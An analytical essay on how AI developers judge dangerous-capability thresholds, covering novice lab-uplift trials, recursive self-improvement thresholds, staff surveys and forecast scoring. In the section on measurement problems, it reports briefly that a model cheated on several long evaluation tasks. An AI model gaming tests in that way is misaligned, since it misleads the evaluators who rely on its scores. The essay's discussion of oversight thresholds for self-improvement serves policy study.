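Hong and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness. Tacit knowledge is one likely reason. In OpenAI's tests, a model has to identify what went wrong from a written account, whereas a beginner at the bench may not notice that anything has gone wrong, or may know what to do but lack the skill to do it. Beginners may also ask the wrong questions. Anthropic finds that even experienced researchers struggle to get the most out of its models.

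A trial of this size can miss a fairly large effect. Suppose the organisers split the 153 people evenly and 10% of those without a model would finish a task. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about ten percentage points either way. If models raised the share who finish from 10% to 18%, the trial would more likely than not miss the increase. The organisers would need almost 400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 10% to 20%, which would matter to an attacker or a government trying to stop one.

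One remedy is to record partial progress as well as completion. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study that did this at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Employees who had never worked in a wet lab carried out an exercise with bacteria, some with an AI reasoning model and others with only the internet. The researchers recorded which segments each person completed, which can reveal an effect even when few people finish. They also observed how participants interacted with the AI, the equipment and one another. Interaction between participants matters because the trial will understate what the model adds if people in the two groups learn from each other.

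### What the trials can say about newer models

The models in the trial by Hong and colleagues were at least a year older than Astra and Mythos 5.1, so the trial cannot show whether those two would help a novice in the laboratory. It is still relevant to the decisions developers were making at the time. Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards to a model in May 2025, a month before the trial began. The trial's result would have been a reason to wait before applying such safeguards under a positive-evidence standard, but not under a rule-out standard, because the trial was too small to exclude a serious effect.

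Newer models seem to help more, at least with written protocols. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, gives figures from the company's own trial on virology protocols. People using Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the best group with Mythos Preview. This is a large improvement, but more than four critical errors could still ruin an experiment, and a better protocol does not improve anyone's laboratory skills.

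Developers can't realistically wait for a trial with people before reaching each verdict. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic reached verdicts on at least five models. The company says it may skip trials with people for models that do not advance the frontier, since the trials are unlikely to change its assessment. That is sensible if its automated tests can identify those models, but the cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 suggest that these tests no longer separate its best models well.

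Researchers could check whether people do better in the laboratory with models that score higher by repeating the same trial every year with current models and giving those models the companies' standard tests. OpenAI could then base its thresholds on the score at which novices start to succeed. It now bases them on how well experts do, which is easier to measure but is a poor guide to what a novice can achieve with a model.

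The choice of comparison group would need care. Zhang and colleagues and the Los Alamos team compared models with the internet at the time of their trials, while OpenAI's High threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. If the internet has become more useful since 2021, the trials will understate uplift as OpenAI defines it.

OpenAI has not said what result would reverse its precaution on Astra. If a trial of Astra showed a modest benefit and no substantial rise in completion, as the 2025 trial did, one committee could call that "meaningful" assistance and keep the model at High, while another could lower the rating. OpenAI could settle this before the next trial starts by naming the smallest rise in novices' success that would count as meaningful and recruiting enough people to detect it.

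## Automated AI research: benchmarks, staff judgement and the pace of progress

A developer can learn how much a model speeds up AI research by observing its own staff, without having to recruit novices and find a laboratory, as it must to measure how much a model helps novices with laboratory work. OpenAI and Anthropic have still found the threshold for automated AI research very hard to judge, because it depends on how much a model adds to a whole research organisation and on how fast AI is improving, and no single test measures either.

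Both companies worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones faster. Anthropic warns that automated AI research alone could make the other dangers in its policy develop very quickly. A developer's models might then cross its biological and cybersecurity thresholds between rounds of testing.

### What counts as a crossing

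OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it is an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or if it brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. At that pace, a generational step such as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks.

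Anthropic has a single threshold for automated AI research, which can be crossed in two ways. A model could become capable of replacing all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Alternatively, the pace of AI progress could double, plausibly because of automation.

| Threshold | What has to be true | Compared with |
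|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI Critical, by ability | An agent does better than human research scientists | Human scientists |
| OpenAI Critical, by pace | A new generation takes a fifth of the time, for several months | Progress in 2024 |
| Anthropic, by ability | Models could replace the whole research staff | The staff, with costs within a factor of five |
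| Anthropic, by pace | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | The expected rate and the fastest past rate, both without much help from AI |

A company's pace of progress does not depend only on how capable its models are. A company whose models could replace every researcher might still progress slowly if it lacked the computing power to run more experiments. Another might double its pace because its researchers make good use of weaker models that could not replace any of them.

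Anthropic's wording also covers research in energy, robotics and weapons development, where fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries. For now the company tests only AI research, because models are probably strongest there and the field is easier to assess.

### How Anthropic defines a doubling

Anthropic illustrates the doubled rate with an ordinary year in which effective compute grows ninefold, threefold from computation and threefold from better algorithms. Two such years would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means making an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain.

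Most of the extra progress would have to come from automation improving algorithms, since better research does not by itself give developers more chips. If computation still grew threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. A 27-fold improvement is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one year.

Anthropic cautions that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. Suppose the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research effort. Tripling the pace would then take nine times the effort. Researchers could truthfully report that AI had made them four times as productive while the company was still well below the threshold.

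Anthropic has changed the baseline for the doubling twice in 2026. In February, it compared progress with the average rate from 2018 to 2024. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, changed the baseline to the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. Since July, progress has also had to be twice the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without such help.

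Suppose the fastest past rate of progress was ninefold a year. New ideas then become harder to find, and progress would slow to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to ninefold. Two years of threefold progress make ninefold, so AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would otherwise have been. This meets the test for a doubled rate under the April wording but not under the July wording, which would require 81-fold progress a year (9 × 9).

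Anthropic confirmed that it would not consider the threshold crossed if the trend in progress stayed steady, even if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. It argued that slowdowns elsewhere may cancel out the gains from AI, so the trend continues. It wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and it admits that this has been difficult to put into practice.

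Another, smaller change in July went in the same direction. In April it was enough that continuing the trend "could lead to" even greater acceleration, but now this has to seem likely.

The clarification makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, and the past rate of progress is easier to observe than the rate in an imagined world without AI. But the company in the example depends on AI for half of its progress, as measured on Anthropic's scale, and has to supervise the systems doing that work. If whatever was slowing progress went away, the hidden acceleration would appear all at once. The change also affects forecasts, because someone who predicted in April that AI would double the pace by the end of the year could be right about AI's contribution even if Anthropic reports that the threshold has not been crossed.

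### OpenAI's tests and its own research staff

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it judged the model to be below the High threshold for self-improvement. It used five tests that it had introduced with the previous model because the older ones had become saturated or contained problems that no model could solve under the test conditions.

The most realistic test uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI reports that this is below its indicative threshold for High but does not give the threshold in the system card. The threshold must be between 33 and 41 solved bugs, so Astra could have missed it by anywhere from one to nine bugs. With so few bugs, the margin of error on Astra's score is about 13 percentage points either way, so a slightly different selection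 of bugs could have put the model above the threshold.

The other tests are further from a researcher's daily work:

- In NanoGPT, the model has one processor and must shorten the training of a small language model. The best human solution cuts the time by 72.38%.
- In PostTrainBench Lite, it has five hours to improve a small open model. It scores 0 if it achieves nothing and 1 if it matches the version that the model's makers tuned themselves.
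- KernelGen tests low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware.
- MLE-Bench Revised consists of 72 problems in the style of data science competitions.

OpenAI mentions an indicative threshold only for the debugging test. It also notes that success on NanoGPT does not show that a model can design and run frontier training.

All five tests measure what a model can do by itself, while the High threshold concerns what researchers can do with its help. A model that gets stuck on nine bugs might still be as useful as a good engineer, because a researcher can give it a hint and move on. But if researchers spend most of their time waiting for computing power, even a model that solves all 41 might add little.

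OpenAI published more direct evidence three days after the verdict. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000, roughly an engineer's salary at many American companies.

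OpenAI counts eight hours of running time as one agent-workday, so a single agent that runs around the clock provides three a day. The 3.1 figure therefore means that each researcher had, on average, only about one agent running all the time. It does not measure how much of the agents' work was useful. In over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, a person had stepped in at least once.

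Use was very uneven. The researcher at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000 a day, over eleven times the median. OpenAI defines its threshold in terms of "every" researcher but does not explain how to combine a large effect on some people with a small one on others.

OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) explained that this system would set its own research questions and need less supervision. An intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, so the announcement does not contradict the verdict on Astra. But neither "intern" nor "automated researcher" is a level in OpenAI's framework, and meeting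 the 2028 goal would not settle whether a model had reached Critical.

The strongest reason to doubt the September verdict is that OpenAI restricted Astra's use in August, so the effects it measured probably came mostly from older models. In July, OpenAI had judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached High (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Yet GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten its predecessor by 16 points on the new tests, and a researcher had used it for the later training of a smaller model, Luna. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Kathy Shi said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work, and that the automated researcher now "is pretty close".

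However, OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than its measures of activity suggest. Researchers ran more experiments than ever in August, but they also had much more computing power. As agents take over the easy tasks, the tasks they cannot do take up more of people's time and slow the rest of the research. High-level planning still made up a tiny share of what the agents produced. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that the agents did a lot of work but were not equivalent to giving everyone a good engineer. It did not explain whether or how it had weighed this evidence against the test scores.

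### Eleven weeks from "below" to High

On 17 November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High threshold for self-improvement and that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave the company credit for "admitting this rather than dodging". OpenAI calls Astra the first model released outside the company to meet the threshold, which leaves open whether an internal model had met it earlier.

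The verdict came 75 days after the one on GPT-6 Astra. Without knowing the September threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the models improved greatly in that time or whether GPT-6 Astra had already come close to High. A forecaster who predicted in September that OpenAI was a year away from High would have been badly wrong about the date of the verdict, though they may have misjudged the model's ability by only a few bugs.

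OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess High capability from those run for information, an improvement because readers can see which results were meant to count towards the assessment. A day later, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report, which groups its evidence into research inputs, processes and outputs. The measures include researchers' views, spending on agents relative to the cost of human labour, and an index of model capability.

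These measures are closer to the wording of the High threshold than any benchmark is. In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much of their research companies have automated. They propose measuring the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, instead of wages. A rising share could mean that machines are replacing people, but also that chips have become more expensive or experiments have grown. They also propose tracking whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work, which neither company's threshold considers.

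### Anthropic turns from tests to its staff

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had saturated most of the automated tests for AI research, and the company said they no longer helped to rule out that it had crossed the entry-level researcher threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to make that judgement. In the end, none of them believed that three months of improvements to its tools would let the model replace an entry-level researcher.

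Five of the 16 respondents at first gave answers suggesting that the model had already crossed the threshold or would within three months. Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic followed up with all five. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

Checking odd answers is sensible, but a fair check would also include some of the people who said no, since they too may have had a different threshold in mind, perhaps a harder one. The episode shows that even the company's own staff had a loose understanding of its working definition, and that asking people again can change the verdict considerably.

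The same employees estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their output by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of this spread must be real, since people do different jobs, but a range that wide suggests they also meant different things by "output".

When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April, the lower threshold no longer applied, and the company had to judge whether the pace of progress had doubled. It drew a trend line through its models' scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. The line had become steeper, and the new slope ranged from slightly less than twice to more than four times the old one, depending on where Anthropic placed the bend.

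A doubled slope would cross the threshold only if automation had plausibly caused much of the increase. Anthropic interviewed the people who made the main advances and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly. Staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive on average, but the company thought this would speed up overall progress by much less than a factor of two. It also relied on everyday experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones.

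The verdict therefore depended less on the slope of the trend line than on whether the progress was attributed to AI or to people. Outsiders could in principle recalculate a trend line from published scores, but they cannot check interviews about unpublished research. Attribution will not get easier, because once researchers use AI for nearly everything, hardly any advance will have come about "without significant help", and there may be no good way to tell which part of an idea came from the model. Anthropic's policy requires only that it be "plausible" that automation contributed substantially. Applied strictly, this wording should make it harder to dismiss a doubling as the work of people alone.

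Anthropic later limited how much Claude Fable 5 helps develop frontier models, while still holding that the threshold had not been crossed. Developers take similar precautions for biology, but the approach fits this danger less well. The threshold describes acceleration inside Anthropic, where staff use the most capable models first, and limits on a released product mainly slow down people outside the company.

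### How well people judge their own speed

The best-known test of such self-reports is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Becker, Rush and colleagues asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose for each task whether the programmer could use AI tools.

The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

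A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with it, while the programmer believed it had taken 80, underestimating the time by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's employees misjudged Opus 4.6 by the same factor, someone who reported twice the output would have produced about a third more. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies, because the tools are now far better and the staff have had much more practice with them. But the programmers in the trial were experienced too, and doing the tasks did little to correct their impression.

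METR began repeating the study with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first study now seemed to finish 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the study for that reason, presumably the ones where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it struggled to record working time for people who ran several agents at once.

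The first study gives good reason to distrust surveys, and the second shows that trials comparing tasks done with and without AI stop working once people depend on the tools. A company could still learn something by randomly giving researchers either its newest model or the previous one for each task. Few would refuse, because they would always have some AI help. Adding up the gains from one model to the next would give a rough estimate of progress since 2024, the baseline for OpenAI's High level, although the errors would add up too.

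Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure only speed on tasks, not how much faster AI was improving, which depends on computing power and on whether researchers choose the right things to try.

Tests of the models also have measurement problems. METR (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete software tasks that would take a person 71 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. The model had cheated on several of the longest tasks, and discarding those attempts left little data. METR still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that it was not far beyond existing models. That reasoning works when a single model might leap ahead of the rest, but it would not detect an acceleration at every leading developer at once.

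### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

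On 29 November, The News International published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company. He said recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the recent gains.

Things may have changed in the weeks between the two accounts, but both could also be true at once. AI may contribute a great deal to each new model while overall progress continues at its old pace, because each further gain takes more work than the last. Anthropic excluded this case from its threshold in July. An observer who asked how much AI contributes would conclude that Google DeepMind was well on its way to automated research, even if the index showed nothing unusual. Google DeepMind's explanation for Argon also raises a problem that Anthropic faced with Mythos Preview. Extra computing power and better AI tools tend to arrive together,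 which makes it hard to tell how much of a gain came from each.

### Whether the thresholds come too late

Critics object that a threshold based on the pace of progress can only confirm an acceleration after it has happened. The objection applies most clearly to OpenAI's wording. If "several months" means six, a company progressing at five times the 2024 rate would make two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it met the condition. It would also have passed through two, three and four times the 2024 rate before reaching five.

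A simple example shows where the delay comes from. Suppose a company finishes a model every two months and scores it on an index that normally rises by one point a month. Quirks of the tests shift each score by about two points either way. If the pace doubles, the company needs about four models, spread over six months, to distinguish the new pace from the old one with reasonable confidence. By then it has made as much progress as it would normally make in a year. If the pace rose fivefold, two models finished two months apart would be enough to detect the change.

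Anthropic's lower threshold is therefore more cautious, but it is harder to tell when a model has crossed it. Crossing OpenAI's would be easy to detect, and most of the delay comes from requiring the speed-up to last for months. This guards against false alarms, which could occur when two releases happen to fall close together. But a fivefold change is unlikely to be a false alarm, so OpenAI would lose little by shortening the wait.

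Both policies partly answer the objection. A model can also cross the threshold by ability alone, before the pace of progress changes, and Anthropic may count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. These provisions would help if the companies could recognise the ability in time. But an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or models that could replace a whole research staff, would come very late in the process, and much of the acceleration could happen earlier, while people still did the parts that models could not. Neither company has published a test for either ability.

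An earlier threshold is a better answer. OpenAI has one in its High level, which took effect in November while Critical was still unmet. Anthropic has had no equivalent since it removed its entry-level researcher threshold, though it writes that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible".

Anthropic has one trigger based on how it uses its models. Its Risk Reports must cover some models used only internally, including any deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research, if the company has determined that they pose significantly greater risks than earlier models. Anthropic can observe such use directly, without estimating how fast research is progressing or how much of that progress is due to AI. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology explores a similar idea in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asking which configurations of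 AI development call for stronger safeguards. Such a threshold might apply, for instance, once AI systems choose and start experiments without a person's approval.

OpenAI replies that it will slow down or stop if it cannot make its systems safe enough, and that it will keep publishing measurements of its progress. Its two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face break-in makes this somewhat more credible, but its figures show how hard it is to slow research by restricting one model. In the week after the new controls on Astra, the computing power going to Astra-class training and experiments fell by a further 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. If those models had already been speeding up research on their successors, much of the acceleration would have shifted to them instead of stopping.

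## Advance forecasts compared with later verdicts

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each publicly predicted that an upcoming model would reach a biological capability threshold. Within months both companies had applied the safeguards for that threshold, but neither had determined that its model had crossed it. Outside forecasters made numerical forecasts, which are easier to score, but OpenAI changed its rating scale before the deadlines for some of their questions.

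### Anthropic's forecast about its next model

In early 2025, Anthropic kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its baseline safeguards, ASL-2. It wrote in the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* that there was "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". Anthropic gave no percentage and did not say which test result would determine whether the next model needed those safeguards.

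In one Anthropic trial, participants had 12 hours to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. Anthropic had registered in advance that an average score of 80% with the model would indicate an ASL-3 capability. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic's employees averaged 27% and 57%, an uplift of about 2.1 times in both groups.

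Anthropic also took two limits from its analysis of real-world threats. An uplift of up to 2.8 times was acceptable, and an uplift of five times or more meant significant extra risk. Nobody could have reached the upper limit on this test, because five times the 24% baseline is 120%. The lower limit corresponds to an average score of about 67%. Anthropic could have estimated the probability that its next model would raise participants' average above 67%, and checked that forecast against the next trial.

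In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed these safeguards but could not rule it out. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related proxy tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

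Whether the forecast came true depends on what "require" means. Anthropic's policy at the time required ASL-3 protections once it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, so by that standard the forecast was right. But Anthropic announced the activation as a precaution that its policy permitted, and said it might remove the protections if it later found the model below the threshold. By that description, nobody yet knew whether the forecast was right.

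The forecast also helped bring about the outcome it predicted. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to put its next most advanced model under stronger protections even if it had not found them necessary, partly to gain practice with them. It might therefore have activated ASL-3 even if Opus 4 had scored lower. The forecast also referred to "our next model", but Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 and found that Sonnet 4 did not approach the threshold. By May, the company was describing its earlier forecast as a "very real possibility" about "near future models", which is easier to fulfil than the original.

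It now seems unlikely that anyone will firmly establish whether Opus 4 crossed its capability threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic still found it hard to say whether far stronger models met CB-1, which has nearly the same wording as the Opus 4 threshold.

### OpenAI's forecast about biology

OpenAI was more specific about how to judge its forecast. On 18 June, it wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology "as measured by our Preparedness Framework". It gave no date or probability. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model" to reach that level.

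OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model from the same family as o3 that can browse the web and run code, 29 days after the forecast. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treated the launch as High but stated that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's Boaz Barak as saying the company could not "say for sure" that the model could do this.

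Someone who had predicted ChatGPT agent's test scores exactly would probably still have got OpenAI's verdict wrong, because the scores were mostly close to those of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High in April. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. It had the highest score of any model on fixing laboratory protocols, but that was still below the experts' combined 54%. On the tacit knowledge test, no model reached the experts' combined 80%.

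ChatGPT agent's clearest gain was in searching the literature. SecureBio chose ten very hard biology questions that depend on finding the right publications, and ChatGPT agent answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven experts who tried the model thought that beginners would still need laboratory skills and good judgement, and that some of its mistakes could set back even people with some experience by months.

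OpenAI based its decision on accumulated progress. It argued that recent gains might each look minor but could together take a model over the threshold, and that earlier models had already been "on the cusp". This is a good reason for caution, but OpenAI did not say how much accumulated progress would be enough, so nobody could have used the argument to predict which model would be the first to count as High.

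OpenAI repeated this explanation almost word for word when it released GPT-5. It was still "treating" launches as High when it assessed GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

### How to score a precaution

Both companies correctly predicted their own actions. It is still unclear whether their forecasts of the models' abilities were correct, because taking a precaution does not establish whether the model has the ability.

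Counting each precaution as a crossing would make forecasts of crossings look more accurate than they are. Suppose a company applies safeguards whenever it sees at least a 20% chance that a model is over the threshold, and it does so for ten models that each have a 20% chance. A forecaster who predicted ten crossings would be scored as right every time, although only about two of the models would have the dangerous ability. Counting each precaution as a failed forecast would be just as misleading, because it would treat every unproven ability as absent.

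Forecasts without numbers can't be scored properly. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the activation for Opus 4 counts as the forecast event happening. Anthropic would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if "substantial probability" meant 70%, but 0.49 if it meant 30%, which is worse than always answering 50%.

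A developer could avoid most of this by forecasting its precautions and its findings separately. For example, it might give an 80% chance that it will apply the safeguards to its next model, and a 25% chance that it will conclude within a year that the model has crossed the threshold. Customers and security teams could use the first forecast to prepare, while outsiders could learn from the second how dangerous the company expects the model to be.

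### Forecasting a rating that OpenAI then changed

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a project that runs forecasting surveys, asked 421 people to predict AI progress in 2025. Four of the questions concerned OpenAI's risk ratings under its 2023 framework. The weapons question, as worded in AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, was whether OpenAI would report a system with "a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN" by the end of 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and "pre-mitigation" means before safeguards.

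Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later compared the median forecasts with the outcomes:

| OpenAI rating by the end of 2025 | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rises from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy rises from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| CBRN rises from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion rises from medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI removed the category |

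The organisers could judge the cybersecurity and autonomy questions on the scale forecasters had used, because OpenAI rated deep research medium for cybersecurity and o3-mini medium for autonomy before it replaced the framework in April 2025.

In an interim update in 2025, AI Digest announced that the CBRN question would resolve as ambiguous, because OpenAI now tracked biological and chemical risks under different rules. The question eventually resolved as yes. Epoch AI explained that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old definition, under which a model was High if it gave anyone with basic training "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a threat.

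That is a fair reading of the old definition, which is similar to the new one in the part about novices. But the question was about what OpenAI would report, and OpenAI had reported a precautionary rating on a new scale.

This decision determines whether the forecasters seem to have had any skill. Their median forecasts for cybersecurity and autonomy have Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.12. If the CBRN question resolves as yes, its score is 0.49 and the average of the three is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The average would have been 0.14 if the organisers had dropped the question as ambiguous, or 0.12 if they had ruled that a precaution was not a High score and resolved it as no.

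Epoch AI attributes the low CBRN forecast mainly to respondents who did not expect models to help non-experts much. It thinks a small part may have come from respondents overestimating OpenAI's reluctance to report a higher risk. The question allowed only one number, so the answers do not separate beliefs about the models from beliefs about the company. The same problem affects Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), which asked users of a forecasting site. Nine forecasters gave it 40%, and the Metaculus page later showed 10%. A low figure there could come from someone who thought the models were harmless or from someone who thought the new framework had made a yes impossible.

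Question writers can prepare for such changes by keeping a copy of the original definition, naming the people who will apply it if the company rewrites its policy, and stating beforehand whether "treated as High" counts as crossing the threshold.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are easier to forecast because the test usually stays the same. A developer can train several small models, record their scores, and fit a curve that relates score to training computation. Since no score can exceed 100%, the curve is usually S-shaped, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

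One way to draw such a curve is to use the odds of a right answer, meaning the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. Suppose a small model scores 20%, or odds of 0.25, and a model with ten times the computation scores 50%, or odds of 1. The odds have quadrupled. If they quadruple with each further tenfold increase in computation, the next model will have odds of 4, or a score of 80%, and the one after that will have odds of 16, or a score of 94%. A straight line through the first two scores would also give 80% for the next model, but it would give the one after that an impossible 110%.

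Small measurement errors grow when forecasters extend a curve. If the middle model's true score was 43% instead of 50%, the odds rise only threefold at each step, and the forecast for the next model falls 11 points, from 80% to about 69%.

METR's template policy uses such curves to help decide whether training may continue. Before scaling up a leading model, a company must argue, partly from scaling laws, that the next round of training will not take the model past a dangerous threshold for which the company lacks safeguards. A third party must then approve the argument. An underestimate of the model's future capabilities would therefore let the company train a dangerous model without adequate protection.

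Anyone who forecasts from a scaling curve also assumes that developers will build the next model much like the last ones. Under METR's template, companies study the effect of elicitation separately, but a sudden change in how models are built is harder to allow for. While the AI Digest survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the previous best was 2%. That score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement.

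Over the whole survey, the median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close:

| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
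| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly exact in large part because the people who answered after the o3 announcement gave much higher figures. The RE-Bench comparison is also inexact, because the question covered seven tasks and the winning score came from only five of them.

The largest miss was on Cybench, and a wrong starting point may explain half of it. AI Digest told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, which is 10 points too low instead of 20.

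Forecasters had done worse a few years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated future scores on three benchmarks. Superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the result that models later reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and experts gave it 21.4%. For the result on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, superforecasters gave 7.2% and experts 25%.

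The improvement since then may be partly due to who answered. Half of the people in the 2025 survey expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so they were more willing than most people to forecast fast progress.

### Two panels on biology, wrong in opposite directions

Two studies of biological risk show that a benchmark forecast can reveal little about what people can do with a model. The first, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems with laboratory experiments. Most participants thought this would happen after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and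 the efficacy of safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

In the second study, forecasters predicted the result of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people what share of each group would complete all three core tasks:

| Forecasters | With the internet only | With AI models too |
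|---|---|---|
| All (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, even though they knew the work best. If the organisers split the 153 participants as evenly as possible, five of 76 succeeded without AI and four of 77 with it. Chance does not explain the forecasters' error, even with numbers this small. Four successes among 77 people make a true success rate above about 13% unlikely, and even the superforecasters predicted 16%.

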